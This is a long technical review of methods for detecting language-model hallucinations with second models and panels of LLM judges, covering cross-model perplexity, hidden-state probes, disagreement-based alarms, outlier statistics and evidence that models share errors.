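CMP did worst when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with passages. Its AUROC was 0.42, against 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that Qwen shared Mistral's weaknesses.

Shared errors would bring the AUROC down towards 0.5, but they don't easily explain a value below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.42 means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which involves no second model, had an even lower AUROC of 0.301. OLMo's answers to the same questions are further evidence against shared errors as the explanation. Comparing them with Qwen's own answers gave an AUROC of 0.849, so Qwen could expose many of OLMo's errors, yet CMP with Qwen as the verifier scored only 0.466.

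A likelier cause is wording, which Gorbett and Jana list as a limitation of the method. If the factory opened in June 2016 and the verifier puts most of its probability on answers that begin with the year, it will give "June" a low probability even though the answer is right. CME depends less on which words the generator used, and it did better on both pairs, at 0.766 for Mistral and 0.843 for OLMo. An evaluator who uses perplexity on free text should at least require a fixed answer format.

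### How strong the verifier has to be

If a verifier always had to be stronger than the generator, nobody could use this method on the strongest model. Gorbett and Jana therefore correlated the AUROC of CMP with the *capability gap*, which is the verifier's accuracy minus the generator's. On MMLU, the correlation was +0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. On TriviaQA, it was +0.63, and the AUROC averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. On GSM8K, there was no clear trend.

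They conclude that a different model of similar strength is enough for multiple-choice questions, while open-ended retrieval calls for a stronger one. This is plausible, because a verifier can lower the probability of a wrong letter just by leaning towards another option, but on an open question it has to know the name or date that the generator got wrong. The +0.63 figure comes from the version of TriviaQA that supplies passages, where knowledge should matter less, but the paper's results for the version without passages work out to a similar +0.61.

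But the capability gap doesn't measure how good the verifier is. Llama 1B is 19 points more accurate than Gemma 270M on MMLU, but it gets only 43% of the questions right, and CMP from this verifier reached an AUROC of just 0.56. The average AUROC was 0.78 in the eleven MMLU pairs with Qwen-7B or Llama 8B as the verifier, and 0.57 in the four pairs with a less accurate verifier. A verifier about the same size as the generator is enough on MMLU if it is good at the task, since the two better verifiers did nearly as well on generators of about their own size (0.78) as on much smaller ones (0.79).

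Gorbett and Jana attribute the MMLU results to diversity, since models from different families make different confident errors. Their data only partly support this. In seven cases, two larger models read a small generator's answers, one from the generator's family and one from another. CMP from the same-family model had the higher AUROC every time, though once by only 0.001. On MMLU, for example, Llama 8B detected Llama 1B's errors better than Qwen-7B did (0.817 against 0.786), although Qwen-7B is the more accurate model. Similar phrasing within a family might explain this on TriviaQA, but not on MMLU, where the answers are single letters.

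In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator, so these experiments did not test whether a weaker model's perplexity can reveal a stronger model's errors.

### Probes for repeated errors

Before a model computes token probabilities, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, one list for each token at each layer. An evaluator can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. This requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, neither of which is needed to compare written answers.

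Tan and colleagues used probes to look for the errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy misses. They trained one probe on the generator's hidden states and another on those of a verifier that read the same question and answer. The warning score combines the two:

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

where s_M is the score from the generator's probe, s_V is the score from the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data. Qwen2.5-14B was the verifier for three of the generators, and Llama 3.1 70B was the verifier for Qwen2.5-14B.

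Across four generators and two sets of questions, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were tested on a different set of questions from the one used for training, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Even the generator's own probe was far better than chance on repeated errors, though it did worse than on errors that vary between samples. This qualifies the claim in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) that methods based on static hidden states fail on repeated errors.

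The size of the verifier mattered more than its family. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Two 3-billion-parameter verifiers, one Qwen and one Llama, each reached 0.813 on its own. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 and Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.869. With the 72B verifier, the best value of λ was 1, which gives no weight to the generator's hidden states.

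Tan and colleagues don't report separately how well the verifier's probe performs on errors the verifier would also make. An evaluator would need that figure to know whether the probe still works when both models have learned the same falsehood.

### Probes that read other models' text

A verifier's probe would be more useful if it worked on text from any model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each detector combines a probe with small trainable additions to the model's weights, and marks invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, supplied the labels.

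Each model then read the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, and all detectors did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognize that some of a larger model's statements are correct. Even the best detectors found only about 70% of the invented items in long answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

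Later work mostly supports the effect of size. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the best detector for a given generator on TriviaQA was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, rather than the one built on the generator itself. Smaller detectors generally transferred worse to stronger generators. But *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) found that a smaller reader sometimes matches or beats the generator at locating the token where a hallucination begins, though the generators tested had only 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

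Size matters much less when the reader has the source document. A reader can notice that the annual report gives no opening date for the Lyon factory without knowing the date itself. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 labelled responses to detect statements that the supplied passages don't support. A reader with 3 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.879 on responses from six generators, and one with 14 billion reached 0.894. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

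Prompting the same readers to judge whether the passages supported a response gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues take this to mean that the readers' hidden states contain information missing from their stated verdicts. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the prompted models were given none.

### What transfer implies about shared knowledge

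In Obeso and colleagues' tests, a second model reading the text was only slightly worse at detecting hallucinations than the model that generated it. Most of the signal must therefore lie in the text itself or in knowledge the models share, because the second model would do much worse if hallucinations left traces only inside the generator.

This doesn't mean that the models represent the information in the same way. *CHORD* (2026) applied probes trained on one model's hidden states directly to another's, using three models with about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The AUROC dropped almost to chance. A probe trained for Llama can detect errors in Qwen's text if Llama reads the text, but it doesn't work on Qwen's hidden states.

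The labels may account for some of the transfer, because Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the answers of all five models in Obeso and colleagues' experiments. A detector that had learned Claude's mistakes would be scored as correct when it repeated them on any model's text. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

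The remaining overlap lets an evaluator build one detector and use it on many generators, including closed ones, but it weakens the case for treating a second model as an independent check. Either model may recognize an invented citation to a court case as unfamiliar if neither has encountered the case, but a false date that both have learned will look ordinary to both. Obeso and colleagues' transfer results are averages over all the labelled items, so they don't show whether the five detectors miss the same fabrications.

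## The case for spread and outliers in a panel's scores

If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether the annual report supports the March 2019 opening date, one of them must be wrong, provided that both were asked the same question and it has a right answer. When all the judges agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a warning system on this asymmetry. The alarms use only counts of the judges' verdicts, with no information about the claims or the correct answers. If two judges disagree on 24 of 100 claims, they have made at least 24 errors between them, so at least one of them has made 12 or more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found roughly this level of disagreement, with different judges agreeing on 76% of items.

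A longer example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a vote among the benchmark's creators. The creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. The alarm tries every possible set of totals for the correct verdicts and checks whether both graders could reach a required accuracy on all three labels. If they couldn't under any set of totals, at least one grader falls short of that accuracy on at least one label.

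Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) reports in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that these counts trigger the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%, but this seems to be a mistake. Suppose the correct verdicts were 6 for the first answer, 15 for the second and 4 ties. The creators could then be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. This fits all the published counts, including how often each pair of verdicts occurred. The counts therefore prove only that one of the graders is right at most two-thirds of the time on some label. Измеренная against human experts' verdicts, GPT-4 was right on just 14% of the ties, so the logical bound is true but far from the real error rate.

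The guarantee is also about the judges, not the text they judge. If a panel passes the Lyon date by 4 votes to 1, the judge who objected may be the one that is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarms to smoke alarms, which can't show what caused a problem or how to fix it.

In practice, evaluators also take agreement between judges as a sign that the verdict is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence, a 2–1 split as medium-confidence and three different verdicts as low-confidence. Logic alone justifies doubt about split votes, but confidence in unanimous ones depends on how often the judges make the same mistake.

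### Measuring the spread

Many panels give scores instead of verdicts, which weakens the guarantee further, since an 8 and a 9 out of 10 can both be reasonable. The evaluator then has to measure how far apart the scores are and decide how far is too far. The most common measure is the *standard deviation*:

s = √((1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²)

where x_1 to x_n are the scores of the n judges and x̄ is their mean. The *range* is simply the highest score minus the lowest. For verdicts, the usual measure is *vote entropy*:

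H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of judges who chose label k. This is the formula for semantic entropy with judges' votes in place of clusters of answers. With five judges and natural logarithms, it is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.50 for a 4–1 split and 0.67 for a 3–2 split.

These measures describe the panel as a whole. To find a single judge who is far from the others, an evaluator can use an outlier score from a statistics handbook, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*:

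M_i = 0.6745 (x_i − x̃) / MAD

Here x̃ is the median score, and MAD is the *median absolute deviation*, the median of the distances |x_i − x̃|. In a normal distribution, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant makes M_i roughly the number of standard deviations between x_i and the median. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest labelling a score an outlier if M_i is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

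Suppose five judges score four claims in a company summary from 0 to 10 for support. The first claim is true and well supported. The second is the invented opening date, which one judge catches. The third is that the Lyon factory is "a key site", which is vague enough to defend or reject. The fourth is a false founding year that appears on many websites but not in the report. For the vote entropy, a score of 6 or more counts as a pass.

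| Claim | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Vote entropy | Largest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9, 9, 8, 9, 7 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | −1.35* |
| Invented date | 9, 9, 8, 2, 8 | 7.2 | 2.64 | 7 | 0.50 | −4.05 |
| Vague | 3, 8, 5, 9, 2 | 5.4 | 2.73 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| False founding year | 9, 9, 9, 8, 9 | 8.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | −0.67* |

*With the MAD set to 1, as explained below.

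The invented date has a mean of 7.2, so it would pass a filter that accepts averages of 7 or more. Its standard deviation is high enough to flag it, but the vague claim's is almost the same, and the two ranges are identical. Only the outlier score separates the two. For the invented date, the median is 8 and the distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 6 and 0, so the MAD is 1 and the score of 2 has an outlier score of 0.6745 × (−6) = −4.05. For the vague claim, the median is 5 and the MAD is 3, so no judge stands out.

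A reviewer's obvious next step with the invented date is to read the dissenting judge's reasons and look for the date in the report. There is no reason to single out one judge for the vague claim, and its wording may be the problem.

None of the measures flags the false founding year. Its standard deviation is the lowest of the four, so a reviewer who checked the claims from highest spread to lowest would reach it last. The risk score in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) is meant to find some of the errors that a panel agrees on by combining the judges' disagreement with other signals, such as whether the verdict changes when the input is slightly altered.

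### Small panels

The more familiar way to find outliers is to flag any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. This can't work with five judges, because no score in a panel of n judges can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, a limit of 2 for five judges. The score of 2 for the invented date is only 1.97 standard deviations below the mean, because the low score itself inflates the standard deviation. This is an example of what Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn about, that some popular rules can't find gross outliers in certain situations.

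A second dissenter makes the problem worse. If the scores are 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2, each low score is only 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, because the two dissenters partly hide each other, an effect statisticians call *masking*. The Grubbs test, a standard test for outliers, has a related problem. According to NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a reference page from the US standards institute, its user has to specify the exact number of suspected outliers, and a wrong number can distort the result. The median-based score still gives both dissenters −4.05. But it measures distance from the majority, whichever side is right, so if a third judge joins the dissenters, the median moves to their side and the two judges who gave a 9 become the outliers.

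The median-based score fails when most of the panel agrees exactly. For the true claim and the false founding year, at least three judges gave the same score, so the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Without a correction, a single 8 among four 9s would count as an infinitely extreme outlier. The usual remedy is to give the MAD a floor, or minimum value, which is 1 point in the table.

The floor largely determines what the filter catches. On a whole-number scale with a floor of 1, a score must be at least 6 points from the median to exceed the 3.5 cut-off, so the filter doesn't flag a 4 alongside four 9s. With a floor of 0.5, 3 points is enough. Neither floor is correct in general, but an evaluator can choose one by looking at how much the judges differ on claims that humans have already judged to be supported.

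Iglewicz and Hoaglin distinguish between labelling outliers for investigation and discarding them, and they accept looser rules for labelling. Looser rules suit a hallucination filter, since a false alarm leads only to a short review. A reviewer of their manuscript remarked that outliers "are sometimes gems", the most valuable information in an investigation. An evaluator who drops the lowest score to get a more stable average may, for example, discard the score of the only judge that caught an invented date.

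Their first example also shows how much looking only at outliers can miss. A faulty instrument setting affected four of twenty measurements, but only one of the four looked unusual, at 17.64 when the others lay between 7.36 and 7.92. Finding the cause of that one value would lead an investigator to the other three. Similarly, if one judge exposes an invented date in a summary, it makes sense to check the summary's other dates, even those the whole panel passed.

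### When a lone dissenter is right

Real judges, unlike Condorcet's voters, may be good at different things. One may know more about the subject, or be better at finding a detail in a long document.

Suppose a panel of five judges checks 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are unsupported. Four of the judges each catch only 10% of the unsupported claims, perhaps because the errors are invented dates that look plausible. The fifth catches 60%. Each judge also wrongly flags 2% of the supported claims, and the judges' errors are independent given whether a claim is supported. The fifth judge is then the only one to flag about 394 unsupported claims (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9⁴) and 166 supported ones (9,000 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴), so about 70% of the claims it alone flags are unsupported.

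If each of the five judges caught 60% of the unsupported claims, only 8% of the fifth judge's lone flags would be right, because more than one judge would usually flag a real error. If the fifth judge had its special ability but wrongly flagged 20% of the supported claims, 19% of its lone flags would be right.

The vote is 4–1 in every case, so it can't show on its own whether a lone flag is worth checking. An evaluator needs to know how often the dissenting judge catches errors the others miss, and how often it flags correct claims. Estimating either rate requires claims with known answers.

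### Disputed claims and strict judges

Some judges give low scores to everything. A panel with one such judge will show a large spread on every claim, which is useless as a warning about any particular claim. An evaluator can remove this effect without labelled answers by *centring* the scores:

x′_ij = x_ij − x̄_j

where x_ij is judge j's score on claim i and x̄_j is that judge's average over all the claims.

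In the invented-date example, the scores were 9, 9, 8, 2 and 8. If all five judges each average 8 across the whole set, the centred scores are 1, 1, 0, −6 and 0, and the standard deviation and outlier score are still 2.64 and −4.05. If the dissenter averages 3 instead, its centred score is −1, the standard deviation falls to 0.75 and the outlier score moves to −0.67. A 2 is close to this judge's normal score, so it is little evidence about the date.

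Centring works only if the judges have scored the same claims, or at least equally difficult ones. It also assumes that a judge with a low average scores harshly by habit. If a model invents dates in most of its summaries and only one judge detects this, that judge's average will be low for good reason, and centring will hide part of the problem it found. It is therefore better to calculate each judge's average on text from several models, or on a set whose quality is known.

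Chance also adds spread unrelated to the claim. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a judge run repeatedly with some randomness gave the same verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, a good part of the disagreement between judges would also appear between two runs of the same judge. Running each judge several times and averaging its scores would reduce this part.

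### Lone flags in a dental-hygiene study

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (October 2026) encountered the problem of interpreting a lone flag in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental-hygiene students, and each model responded to 200 scenarios. Five judges then marked whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning either an invented or unsupported claim presented as fact or a patient detail that the scenario didn't give.

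The judges flagged very different numbers of responses. The lowest rate was 3.5%, for Granite-4.2-30B on the Granite model's responses, and the highest was 39%, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the Qwen model's responses. These are the totals for both models:

| Judge | Responses flagged (of 400) | Lone flags | Flags shared with another judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 121 | 39 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 | 15 | 80% |
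| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69 | 8 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51 | 2 | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 16 | 3 | 81% |

The 67 responses with a lone flag are 42% of the 159 that any judge flagged. Of the other 92, which had two or more flags, DeShong and colleagues report that Granite-4.2-30B failed to flag 79, and it flagged the remaining 13 along with another judge. Ignoring lone flags would discard all 67 responses, while reviewing them would send 67 more responses to an expert.

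GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 of the 67 lone flags, including 29 on the Qwen model's responses. It may have found hallucinations that the others missed or flagged responses that had none. No dental-hygiene expert graded the responses, so DeShong and colleagues treat the lone flags as uncorroborated and plan to include them in a later expert review.

The published scores contain some evidence for each reading. The judges also rated *faithfulness*, which is similar to hallucination but scored from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol gave both models higher average faithfulness than Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Qwen3.8-27B did, yet flagged far more hallucinations than either. This suggests that it applied a lower threshold to the yes-or-no hallucination question, perhaps flagging a response for one minor unsupported detail, rather than finding more unsupported content overall.

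When one judge flags a response and the others don't, the others' passes aren't strong evidence that the response is clean. Across two versions of the Qwen model, 35 responses reached the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 51% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol 49%, but Granite-4.2-30B flagged only 6%. If a judge rarely flags even these responses, its pass on a response that GPT-6.1 Sol has flagged is only weak evidence that the response is clean.

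A shared flag is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the judges flagged whole responses. Two judges may have flagged the same response for different sentences, in which case neither flag supports the other. Asking each judge to quote the claim it is flagging would show which flags concern the same claim.

The judges also differed in strictness on the other scores. For clinical correctness, their averages for the Granite model ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, while no judge's averages for the two models differed by more than 0.036. Centring would remove the differences in strictness, but much of the disagreement would remain. GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rankings of individual responses had a correlation of only 0.58. A judge's overall strictness doesn't affect its ranking, so the two judges must also have disagreed about which responses were better.

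### Calling a third judge

An evaluator can also use disagreement to decide when to ask for another opinion. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand public policy in China and the United States. For open-ended questions, the researchers drew two judges at random from a pool of four: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge compared the answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The final score was the average of the two.

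They scored ten answers three times each to check how stable the scores were. If the two judges differed by more than one point, a third judge scored the answer, and the final score was the average of all three. The standard deviation of two scores is half their difference, so the third judge was used when the standard deviation was above 0.5.

The final scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.29. In a separate comparison with human experts, the judges' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.87 and came within one point of them 94% of the time. These results support the scoring method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the third judge. Because the judges score in half points, an average of two must be a multiple of 0.25. Three of the thirty final scores (4.33, 3.67 and 4.67) are not, so the third judge was called at least three times. The paper doesn't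 compare these scores with the ones two judges alone would have given.

The rule saves work because most answers need only two judges, and a third is called only when they disagree. But the average is the wrong score to keep for finding hallucinations. If the first two judges give an answer 4.5 and 2 and the third gives it 4.5, the average is 3.67, which looks the same as if all three had found the answer mediocre. The median is 4.5, which hides the objection completely. An evaluator who wants a warning should record that the third judge was called and keep all three scores, so that a reviewer can see who objected and why.

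## The objection that models share their errors

If an evaluator calls a third judge only when the first two disagree, the third never checks a false claim that both have passed. Every method that relies on disagreement to detect hallucinations has this weakness, because disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the models make.

For example, the whole panel scored the false founding year 8 or 9, and no threshold can separate those scores from the scores of a true claim. Adding judges that make the same mistake only makes the verdict look more certain. When disagreement determines which claims reviewers check, they correct the errors that models make separately and miss the ones the whole panel agreed on. Readers who take unanimity as confirmation will trust those claims most.

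The strength of this objection depends on how *correlated* the models' errors are, meaning how much more often the models get the same items wrong than they would if their errors were independent.

### A floor that more judges cannot lower

Suppose each judge in a panel of k passes a false claim with probability m. With probability s, all the judges share one outcome, perhaps because they learned about the company from the same web pages. Otherwise they err independently. In the shared case, all of them miss the claim with probability m, and in the independent case with probability m^k. Together:

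P(all k miss) = s·m + (1 − s)·m^k

Let m be 0.3 and s be 0.2:

| Judges | All miss, independent errors | All miss, 20% shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 6.0% |

With five judges, about 6% of false claims get past the whole panel, roughly 25 times as many as if the judges' errors were independent. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below s·m, which is 6% here. Going from five judges to nine nearly doubles the cost and lowers the share of missed false claims by a fifth of a percentage point.

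In the first row, each judge misses 30% of false claims whether or not the errors are shared, so an evaluator who tests one judge at a time can't detect the sharing. Detecting it requires comparing the judges' results on the same claims. The chance that two given judges both miss a false claim exceeds m² by s·m(1 − m). Dividing this excess by m(1 − m), the variance of a single judge's errors, gives s. In this model, s is therefore the correlation between any two judges' errors, and an evaluator can estimate it from claims with known answers.

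The formula treats an error as shared by all the judges or by none. In practice, three of five judges may share a misconception that the other two don't have, which splits the vote. This partial sharing raises the measured correlation without hiding the error, so using a measured correlation as s can overstate the floor.

### The same wrong option

The largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to every question. It covers 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the study measures how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both answered wrongly. This excludes agreement on right answers, which any two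 competent models will show.

On HELM, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

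Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. Their regression on the HELM data predicts an agreement rate of 0.60 on wrong answers for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. If this pattern continues, a second model will be less likely to contradict the mistakes that more accurate models still make.

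Models from different companies are not necessarily different models, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An evaluator who put both on a panel would get little independent evidence from the second.

The share of errors that a second model would leave undetected depends both on these rates and on how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Suppose again that two models are each right on 70% of questions, this time with four options. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their answers instead match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, this figure falls to 90%. If, in addition, the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions that the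 first gets wrong, rather than 30%, the figure falls to 84%, and the second model repeats 36% of the first one's errors. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers how often wrong answers match, but not how often models fail on the same questions.

The random baseline also makes the objection look stronger than it is. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two models with nothing in common would often choose the same plausible one. Questions without listed options leave more room for different mistakes, which may be one reason the second model in Tan and colleagues' open-ended test rarely repeated the first one's errors.

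In a test closer to a panel's scoring, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each score. The resulting errors had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. When two models overrate the same résumé, their scores can be close together even though both are wrong. But part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because a human rating that is too low makes both models appear too generous by the same amount.

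They also used single models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own developer or family.

### Faulty questions and missing documents

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Every pair of models gave matching wrong answers more often than expected from random choice, by at least 2.97 standard deviations and a median of 13.15.

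Such values rule out chance, but they don't measure how strongly models share errors, because they grow with the number of questions. The median pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong. At that number, a value of 13 means the two models gave the same wrong answer on only about 19% of those questions, compared with about 13% expected at random. That excess is much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found on similar questions.

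On 160 of the questions, all 37 models were wrong, but they usually didn't agree on the answer. The share choosing the most popular wrong option ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. An evaluator could therefore have noticed disagreement on most of these questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. In six of those seven, the models agreed because the question was faulty, with either a wrong listed answer or more than one correct option. A panel of five would be unanimously wrong more often than one of 37, because fewer models could dissent, but the same doubt about the answer key would apply.

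Multiple-choice options can also cause agreement by themselves. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each and with the options in random order. On three questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, leaving only the options, it still strongly preferred some of them. Two models can therefore agree on a wrong option because both favor something in its wording, which can't happen when models write their own answers.

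Newer models also make matching mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, ranging from Cohere's Command R of August 2024 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is far above the rate for random choice, though the average would be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always agrees with itself.

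A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, and 15 independent voters of that accuracy would reach about 0.98. But the vote still beat the average model by ten points, so the models' errors were far from identical. The vote also trails Gemini partly because it gives Command R, which scored 0.577, the same weight as Gemini.

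The figures weaken the case for voting more than the case for using disagreement as a warning. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on only five. The majority was wrong on about 48 questions, and on at least 43 of those some model disagreed with it and gave the right answer. Flagging every disagreement would have caught those errors, but it would also have flagged many questions that the majority got right. All 15 models were right on only 95 questions, and on 205 some were right and some were wrong.

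Manrique and colleagues found several reasons why the hardest questions were hard. Some asked about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. The wording of one answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", contradicted itself. These causes call for different responses from an evaluator. A faulty question is a problem with the test rather than the models. A missing document makes every model fail for the same reason, and supplying it may help all of them.

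Manrique and colleagues also report that models cluster by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than Kim and colleagues' result, because the measure also counts agreement on right answers, so two accurate models will be close even if they never make the same mistake.

### Agreement within one model and between providers

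If a model repeats an error in every sample, detecting it through disagreement requires a second model. How much the second model helps depends on how common such errors are and whether it makes them too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides substantial evidence on how common they are and a little on whether other models share them.

The main data come from 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course, who drew 50 answers per question from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of its results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model that was at least as accurate, was that consistent for 62% of its results on the same questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

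All of these results measure agreement within one model. They show that self-consistency is a poor warning of errors on hard questions for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but they don't show that a different model would make the same mistakes.

Ding tested that separately, and describes the test as exploratory. Three Claude models answered 46 of the same questions ten times each, and Ding looked at the questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude model got wrong. To estimate how often they would match by chance, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions, which preserves each model's preference for particular option letters:

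| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third isn't (p = 0.07). The shared mistakes were mostly confident ones, which both models repeated in most of their samples. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong.

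These rates are imprecise because each comparison has only 12 to 15 questions. Ding also couldn't control the sampling settings for the Claude models, and some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer listed. The comparison leaves out the errors that the second model exposed by disagreeing. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions in Ding's other runs. If it was also wrong on about half of these 46, Haiku and Sonnet repeated roughly two-fifths of its errors and Opus repeated a quarter. An evaluator would have had no warning of those repeated errors, but using a second provider would have exposed most of GPT-4.1's errors.

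The position of the options may explain part of this agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, and mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D less often than the other options, wherever the right answer was. If an evaluator shows two judges the same options in the same order, the judges can agree because they favor the same position, even if they would not agree on the content.

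### Questions with no answer

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they all lack the knowledge needed to identify the error. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies wrong answers by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it assigns their tokens high probability. Errors with both properties are *entrenched*. Repeated sampling and token probabilities both miss these errors, and Chauhan argues that only a judge with independent training can detect them.

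Chauhan tested three generators on short factual questions and, for each one, took the best result from four judges: the generator itself, the other two generators and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On TriviaQA, the best judge detected Llama 3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.651 for GPT-4o and 0.627 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder for other models to recognize. However, three generators is a small sample, and the pattern would also appear if the models shared no errors and the small model's errors were just easier to detect.

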